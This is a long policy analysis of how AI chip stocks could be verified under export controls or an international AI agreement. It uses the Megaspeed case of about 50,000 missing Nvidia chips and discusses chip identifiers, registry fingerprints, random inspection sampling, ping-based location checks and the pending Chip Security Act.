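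According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraqi government scientists dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and did not tell the inspectors because they were afraid of how he would react. Saddam himself was also less open because he wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had such weapons.

Iraq's claims to have destroyed bombs were easier to check than its claims to have destroyed liquid agents. In early 2003, Iraqi workers dug up the remains of R-400 bombs, and inspectors could count the fragments. They could not count the anthrax that Iraq said it had poured into the ground twelve years earlier. Broken AI chips can also be counted, provided that owners keep them or send them back to the maker.

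Iraq's legal duty to account for its weapons also made the gap look like stronger evidence than it was, because Iraq could breach that duty through missing paperwork even if it had no weapons left. An agreement on AI chips could reasonably punish a country for bad records, but other governments would still need separate evidence before treating the missing chips as a working data centre.

### The Megaspeed gap

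The closest thing to a public test of the method on AI chips is the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that operates in Malaysia and Indonesia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that it was part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, until 2023. Within three years it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Bloomberg took its figure of about 136,000 imported chips from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data for 2023 to November 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). The chips were worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's checks found about 86,000, a gap of about 50,000.

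With a counting error of 2 per cent on each side, the standard errors are 2,720 and 1,720 chips, which combine to about 3,200:

50,000 ÷ 3,200 ≈ 15.5 standard errors

Both counts would need errors of around 15 per cent for the gap to be as small as two standard errors. The dispute is therefore about what each count covered and where the other chips were.

Megaspeed's gap also affects estimates of total smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, nearly two-fifths of the computing capacity in its database of alleged diversions. If inspectors found them all in a Malaysian warehouse, Epoch would have to lower its total for China substantially.

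### What Nvidia and Megaspeed said

Nvidia has said throughout that it found no evidence of diversion, but its description of the count has changed. In October 2025 a spokesman told The New York Times that employees had visited Megaspeed that week and confirmed that it was running a small commercial cloud. In mid-November Nvidia said the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be".

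A month later Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. It had also inspected separate warehouses but would not say whether they held enough chips to close the gap, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later went further and said the company had "counted every one", according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

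These statements could all be true if Nvidia found the remaining chips during later visits. But Nvidia has not published how many chips were in the warehouses, so outsiders can't check. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

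Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips and says it complies with American export controls. American officials have also been investigating whether it is really a Chinese company, which could make its rentals to Chinese customers unlawful, but the answer would not explain the missing 50,000 chips.

There is less public evidence for the allegation that chips physically went to China. American officials suspected it after they inspected a Malaysian site in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. People familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that the officials had no conclusive evidence. A company may leave equipment in boxes because it plans to ship it elsewhere after the inspectors leave, but lawful operators also receive chips before their buildings are ready.

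Grunewald also quotes The Information, which reported, based on people familiar with a related Chinese company, that Megaspeed either rented its chips out remotely or shipped them into China. This doesn't establish how many, if any, of the 50,000 chips were shipped there.

### Running the checks on Megaspeed

Timing could explain part of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc describes. Bloomberg's import total runs through November and seems to include them, while Nvidia made its count in late 2025. If Nvidia counted before this batch arrived, the true gap at the time was about 32,500 chips. With a 2 per cent error in both the import total and Nvidia's count, that gap is still 11 standard errors from zero.

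A confusion of units could explain even more of the gap, but the prices make this unlikely. Over half of the 136,000 chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose packages contain two dies each. If the import figure counted dies and Nvidia counted packages, at least 34,000 of the missing chips would be the result of double counting. However, the November batch was worth about $787 million, or $45,000 per chip, which is close to the usual price of one package with its share of the server. If the figure counted dies, each package would have cost about $90,000.

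Checking each generation separately makes the gap look worse. Cryptopolitan says that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If they saw 5,000 of the more than 68,000 imported, over 63,000 Blackwells would be missing, which is more than the whole gap. The teams would then have to have found about 81,000 older chips, although the import data include fewer than 68,000.

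The customs data could have missed at least 13,000 older chips, which would fit Bloomberg's description of its total as a minimum. If so, the 50,000 gap understates how many Blackwells need an explanation. Or the report of a few thousand Blackwells may cover only some of Nvidia's visits. A list of serial numbers by model would settle the question quickly, and Nvidia may well have one.

The import figure combines data from Malaysia and Indonesia, so a chip that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could be counted twice. No public evidence suggests that this happened on a large scale, and Bloomberg may have allowed for it. The shipping records would help check for double counting, since they name the exporter and the port of loading. One entry from June 2024 lists $25.4 million of servers with Nvidia H800 chips, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.

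Makers' stock can't explain the gap because the chips had already left their suppliers. Goods in transit probably don't explain most of it either, because customs had recorded the chips' arrival, and most of the Blackwells had reached the region over six months before Bloomberg published its report in December 2025. Losses on this scale are also implausible, since 50,000 chips would be 37 per cent of everything Megaspeed imported.

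That leaves re-exports and uninstalled stock. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting AI chips only since July 2025. Cryptopolitan reports that Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. A chip that arrived in April and left in June would have no permit, even if its owner had obeyed Malaysian law. To trace it, investigators would need ordinary customs declarations from Malaysia and from the next country the chip entered.

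Megaspeed could plausibly have stored the chips, because it was buying just before an American permit system for Southeast Asia was due to begin, although the Trump administration later scrapped the system. A lawful company could have bought two years' worth of chips before permits were required, as American importers stocked up before the 2025 tariffs, but smugglers would have had the same reason to hurry.

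At 72 chips per rack, 50,000 Blackwells would fill about 700 racks, which a few warehouses could hold. Running them would be much harder to hide, because they would need about 105 MW at the power per chip that Epoch AI uses for Abilene. But storing them would leave about $1.7 billion of equipment idle, at the average import price. Thairath Online notes that Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, so whoever financed the purchases would presumably have wanted some revenue.

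The easiest explanation to prove is that the chips are in storage. Megaspeed or Nvidia could name the warehouses and say how many chips each one holds, and independent inspectors could count the chips at every warehouse on the same day. If they found about 50,000, nobody would need to trace the money.

### The investigations

The US government confirmed on 16 November 2026 that it was criminally investigating Megaspeed. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales, and later handed the lead to Justice. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement* reports that agents also visited Megaspeed's sites to verify how it was using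 the chips.

The departments promised action on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which confirms that there was an investigation but not that there was a crime. They said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six separate smuggling investigations, but they did not publish a count of Megaspeed's chips or say how many they thought were missing.

Singapore's police and customs service have been running their own investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025, over suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else. Evertiq describes the suspected offences as breaches of Singaporean law, so a conviction would not necessarily prove that chips had reached China.

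Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 and says it has since banned all sales and shipments to the company, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. Yet Malaysian records list imports of at least 17,544 more chips in November 2025. A server maker could have sold them from existing stock, or another reseller could have supplied them, but the public reports do not identify the seller.

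A maker's sales ban therefore can't replace import records in the balance. An analyst who relied on Nvidia's list and set Megaspeed's imports to zero after June would have left out about an eighth of all its known chips. If Nvidia had counted those omitted chips at a data centre, they would have filled part of the existing gap, and fewer of the earlier chips would have seemed to be missing.

Malaysia's investment and trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's chips left the country. On 13 November 2026, the ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but only as part of routine monitoring.

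The ministry also said its records are incomplete because companies need no permit to import AI chips into Malaysia, although they must not give customs false information (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). It therefore has to reconstruct Megaspeed's imports from customs declarations before it can compare them with exports. It has not announced a result, and the inquiry alone does not show that any chips were re-exported.

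On 12 November Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle whether chips are missing if the firm records each chip's serial number and compares the list with the import records. A total alone would be less useful, because chips that Megaspeed bought or borrowed after 2025 could make up for missing ones.

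### The rack in Shanghai

Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia equipment was at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) and had given the rack's serial number in its loan documents. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

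A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server at the same site when it took out a loan in late 2025. It also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. Exporting Blackwell chips, including the GB200, to China has always required an American licence.

The loan documents are good evidence that the equipment was in Shanghai, though a borrower could in principle pledge something it does not have. They do not show how the equipment got there. Shuoyao says its ties with Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", and Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had ever owned the rack. Even if Megaspeed had owned it, the rack's 72 chips would account for only about 0.14 per cent of the 50,000.

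Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. On 30 November it said it was checking whether it had shipped the rack to a client in Malaysia in 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). A match would be strong evidence that this rack had gone from Malaysia to China. Investigators would still need the names of the client and any later owners to find out whether the rack's chips were among those missing from Megaspeed's balance.

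## Tracking individual chips by identifier and inspection

Bloomberg's reporters could connect the Shanghai rack with Gigabyte because a loan document gave its serial number. Item accounting would make that kind of tracing routine. It keeps a record of each chip under its own identifier, so officials can compare lists of chips instead of estimated totals:

missing chips = identifiers that should be in the country − identifiers that someone has accounted for

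In the invented country, the checks on the balance left 1,500 chips unexplained. With identifiers, officials would have a list of those chips, each with its model and last known holder. If one distributor was the last holder of 1,100 of them, officials could start there. The 1,200 chips declared by both an owner and its tenant would have shown up immediately as duplicates, and a chip from outside the records could no longer be counted in place of a missing one of the same model.

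Registries contain errors too. If clerks entered one identifier in a thousand wrongly in a registry of 20 million chips, about 20,000 chips would appear to be missing. Officials could resolve each of those cases by finding the chip, but they could not correct a wrong average price by visiting a data centre.

### From the factory to the inspector

Modern processors already have identifiers. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the electronic chip ID (ECID), a number that the factory writes into each die by blowing tiny fuses before packaging. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it by connecting a standard adapter to the circuit board's test pins, without opening the chip's package.

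Nobody can restore a blown fuse. A holder could spoil the chip's identifying number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen number would require opening the package and rebuilding part of the circuit with a focused ion beam. Laboratories can look for traces of that work. Anyone who knows a fixed number could also build a device that repeats it. A chip that holds a secret cryptographic key gives better proof, because it can sign a random message that the inspector has just chosen.

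The factory's production record should list every die and whether it worked. The packaging company then has to record which dies went into which package. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so without this second record a registry could count one accelerator as two.

A registry holds each chip's owner, location and status, and the seller and buyer both report every transfer. Cankaya cites a scheme by Zhang and Guin (2019) in which each company in the supply chain signs the identifier as it hands the chip on. The last signature shows who most recently acknowledged having the chip. A shell company could still sign for 1,000 chips and smuggle them out the next day, so inspectors also have to visit buyers and read the identifiers there.

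### A fingerprint of TSMC's record

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), infers from how chip factories work that TSMC almost certainly has a record of every AI chip it has made. TSMC has not confirmed this. Even if the record exists, someone could tamper with it. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's process secrets, and investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 photos of confidential material. An insider with similar access to the production database might delete the entries for chips that smugglers had taken.

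Under the proposed remedy, TSMC would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record. A hash function turns any data into a short number that changes completely if a single character of the data changes. TSMC would hash each chip's entry, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one number remained. The result is a Merkle tree, and the final number is its root. TSMC would publish only the root, and a new one whenever it added a batch of chips. Browsers already use the same method to check public logs of website security certificates.

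With 20 million entries, the tree has 25 levels. To prove that a particular chip was in the record, TSMC would give an inspector that chip's entry and 25 hashes, from which the inspector could recalculate the root. To prove that nobody had deleted anything, TSMC would have to show the whole list to inspectors with clearance, who would recalculate the root from all the entries.

A match would prove that the list had not changed since TSMC published the root, but not that it was complete at that time. If an employee left out one lot of 25 wafers before publication, about 1,000 chips could be missing from the record (at roughly 40 working chips per wafer), and the root would still match. Cankaya considers a fraudulent original record far-fetched, since someone would have had to make secret chips before there was much reason to and then pressure TSMC without any outsider noticing. That seems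 right for hundreds of thousands of chips but less obviously right for a thousand. Checking the record against wafer purchases would help detect omissions of either size.

The fingerprint also doesn't show where a chip went. TSMC knows which company it delivered the chip to, but that company may be several sales away from the final owner. Publishing the fingerprint early is still worthwhile, because it costs almost nothing and a fingerprint published before a dispute is more credible than one published during it. Cankaya also argues that both the United States and China could trust a record from a company that neither controls, though China may not see a Taiwanese company that way.

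### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to read every identifier. If they pick chips at random from the registry and go to see whether each is where its owner declared, then:

chance of finding at least one absent chip = 1 − (1 − share absent)ⁿ

Here n is the number of checks. If 1 per cent of chips are absent, each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that 300 checks find no absent chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 95 per cent. The table applies the formula to the invented country's 112,000 installed chips.

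| Share absent | Chips absent | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 11,200 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,120 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 112 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips absent and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Three hundred checks would also detect a 1 per cent absence among 15 million chips, but 1 per cent would then be 150,000 chips. Detecting a smaller share takes more checks. MIRI's draft agreement would ban clusters of more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. To detect the absence of 16 chips from the 112,000, inspectors would need about 19,000 checks, even if they never checked the same chip twice.

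The formula assumes that each check is independent, but chips arrive in racks and may go missing a whole rack at a time. If the missing 1 per cent consists of whole racks of 72, inspectors who read every chip in five racks have checked 360 chips but made only five independent draws, so their chance of finding a missing chip is about 5 per cent. Reading one chip in each of 300 randomly chosen racks would raise that chance to 95 per cent.

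Owners must also submit their lists before they learn which chips the inspectors will ask for, and must have little time to move chips afterwards. Identifiers make it much harder to borrow chips for the day of a visit, because a borrowed chip's identifier won't match the one on the list.

Sampling at declared sites cannot find an undeclared one. If the invented country truthfully declared 112,000 installed chips but kept 8,000 more in a secret building, inspectors could check all 112,000 and find every one in place. The other 8,000 would not be on the list from which inspectors draw their sample. Inspectors could discover them only by comparing the registry with a complete record of the chips that factories made and shipped. That comparison would produce a list of identifiers and last known holders, but finding the building would still require informants, intelligence or luck.

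### Proposals for verifying an agreement

The idea of using chip tracking to verify an AI agreement goes back at least to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed that inspectors verify how companies train large models. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine the logs of some of the chips. This works only if inspectors know about the chips, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain to stop anyone from amassing untracked ones. Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control concluded that states could probably keep the difficulties of such hardware-based verification manageable if they prepared in advance.

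Scher and Thiergart judged tracking chips more effective than searching for secret data centres. One of their reasons is that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a country could spread a forbidden project over buildings that each look too small to matter. Knowing how many chips were missing would still give an upper limit on the project's size.

Baker and colleagues (2025) rely less on any single record. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and human measures such as whistleblower programmes. The security features and devices can monitor only chips that inspectors have already located. Whistleblowers are therefore especially valuable for finding undeclared chips, because an employee can report a building that isn't on any list.

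MIRI's 2025 draft agreement sets a limit of 16 H100e outside monitored sites. This is stricter about where chips may be than most of the other proposals, which would let owners keep their chips and verify how they use them. The limit makes inspection simpler because a large cluster outside those sites is a violation whatever its owner uses it for. The draft also requires parties to find existing chips quickly, and an appendix describes several ways to do so.

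Plan A, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, describes a joint American and Chinese regime in which AI development continues, pauses in the mid-2030s and then resumes. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, reports that the regime tracks 98.5 per cent of chips and relies on audited sites called "whitesites". The plan reportedly allows one or two years to develop verification methods that do not require the two countries to trust each other. It also assumes a window of about ten years before anyone could build untrackable computing power.

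In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is still about half the capacity that Epoch AI estimated at Abilene in November 2026. If the reported 98.5 per cent of chips tracked applied to the same 200 million, about 3 million H100e would be untracked, six times as many as the covert project uses. To detect 500,000 H100e from estimated totals, analysts would need a combined standard error of less than 0.1 per cent.

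The plan's developers accept that such a project might exist. They have explained online that they expect it to progress slowly because it has so little computing power, and that they think a project of that size would very likely be discovered. Their argument weakens if the covert project can copy better algorithms from the lawful ones, which the plan tries to limit by having lawful developers advance mainly by using more chips. A state that valued secrecy enough might also accept slow progress, particularly during a pause when its competitors were making none.

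### Old chips, other factories and scrap

A registry that starts today must also cover chips that makers have already sold. TSMC's record would help, because it probably covers past years. Officials could start with the full list of identifiers and ask owners to claim their chips, rather than rely on a census to find them all. If owners claimed 95 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 1 million would remain unclaimed, twice the capacity of Plan A's covert project. Many of these chips would be broken or belong to small firms that had missed the deadline or gone out of business. Makers could encourage owners to register by limiting warranty repairs and software support to registered chips.

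TSMC's record also leaves out chips from other manufacturers, notably Samsung and SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer in China. The record presumably includes the 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made and Huawei obtained through intermediaries, but those entries would be misleading about the customer. An agreement would need a second record for SMIC's production, and foreign inspectors to check it against the wafers and memory that the factory used. Otherwise, China could add chips to its stock that no record would list as missing.

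Scrap is easier to account for with identifiers than with totals. In an earlier example, the invented country's government hid 8,000 chips by reporting 13,000 retirements instead of 5,000. Under item accounting, it would have to list the identifiers of those 8,000 chips and hand over their remains. It could not substitute broken chips from another source, because their identifiers would not match. Inspectors could check a random sample of the scrap, using the same formula as for working chips. An owner could still exploit the fact that some chips are too badly damaged for their identifiers to be read. A few such chips are inevitable, but an owner who reported thousands would have to explain what had damaged so many, such as a fire.

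A complete registry would reveal how many chips each buyer is buying and where it keeps them, which companies treat as trade secrets and armed forces as military secrets. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in weapons, so a registry might have to leave those out. Data centre owners could use fingerprints again to keep most of this information secret. An owner could publish the root of its chip list and then reveal only the 300 entries that inspectors choose at random. Before publishing the root, it should mix a secret random number into each entry, because lot numbers and wafer positions are easy to guess. A person or machine would still have to compare the full registry with the full production record, and would see everything in both unless the two sides used more elaborate cryptography.

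### Checking locations from a distance

Visiting 300 racks in dozens of countries is slow, so much of the recent interest is in checking locations remotely. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who worked with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, to compare the options. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. They wanted a method that was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspection and ping-based location verification met all four criteria.

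In the ping-based method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from a server in Singapore, so its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's holder can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the chip cannot appear to be in Singapore. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and let a machine in Singapore answer with it.

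CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China. It may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait, and it is too coarse to identify which of two neighbouring buildings holds a chip.

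Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on a suspicious result. For stock-flow accounting, inspections can also count chips still in crates, which have no power and cannot answer a ping. Remote checks would miss this uninstalled stock, which is what makes the balance hard to interpret.

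*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes combining timed replies with a central chip registry. Officials would use the registry to see which chips should reply, and a missing reply from a chip registered as running would be a reason to investigate. Without a registry, officials would learn only about chips whose owners chose to take part.

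### Tracking already in use

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is free software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs and verify them cryptographically. It estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the tool. Customers could then use it to show American export officials which chips they had and where.

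Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is around 1.4 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped outside China by October 2025, and counting later sales would lower the share. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. In the announcement, Nvidia also did not explain how it would treat chips that a neocloud already owns, or a buyer that installs the software on some of its chips and leaves the rest in a warehouse. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment, as it did with Megaspeed.

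Governments have sometimes tracked shipments rather than individual chips. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) lists Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the companies whose products were involved. A tracker can reveal a shipment's route, but it stops being useful once someone unpacks the server, and this method covers only the few shipments that officials already suspect.

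### The objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives seem to have been more confident in private. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that checking locations is infeasible. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) adds that developers have already demonstrated the ping-based method on H100s.

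Security is a more serious concern. In August 2025 Nvidia published a blog post opposing kill switches and backdoors in its chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar case against location verification. Supporters reply that measuring how long a chip takes to respond gives nobody control over it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also says that the method protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. The supporters' reply is convincing about kill switches, which are a different feature, but less complete about software flaws, since any program that communicates with an outside server can contain them. Physical inspection avoids that risk but costs more.

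A registry of chip locations can help detect smuggling, but it can't show who is using the chips remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* questions the value of location tracking for this reason, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A stock-flow balance has the same limitation.

The people who sell the chips worry about cost and delay. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says companies once sent employees to follow a production run from the factory to its destination and account for every sealed crate, which would be impractical for millions of chips. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*,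 that new American rules were adding another layer of checks for honest customers, but that he would install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. The CAIS Action Fund similarly argues that officials could approve more exports if they could see where the chips ended up.

### The law in December 2026

No American law yet requires AI chips to report their location. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025, with a companion bill in the Senate. According to FDD Action (2026), the bill aims to make chip manufacturers adopt technical measures that detect and prevent smuggling.

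In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act that lets the Commerce Department choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers hardware and software features as well as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce could therefore satisfy the law with visits alone. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could hide chips beforehand. The sampling formula supports this objection because it holds only if the owner can't predict which chips inspectors will check. Commerce could still choose random inspections under the quoted text.

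*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July 2026 that senators planned to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that the final text could appear within days. One of the other bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Separately, in May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling, but the House still had to act on it.

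Export rules have moved faster than legislation. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls by renting chips in other countries. According to Martin, the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Officials could use the licence applications to list buyers and quantities in the countries where they most suspect diversion, though the rules do not by themselves create a registry of individual chips.

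If Congress passes the March version of the Chip Security Act, Commerce will have up to a year to require security mechanisms on chips. The requirement would then apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. A chip already in a foreign warehouse would apparently need no security mechanism if it stayed there with the same owner.
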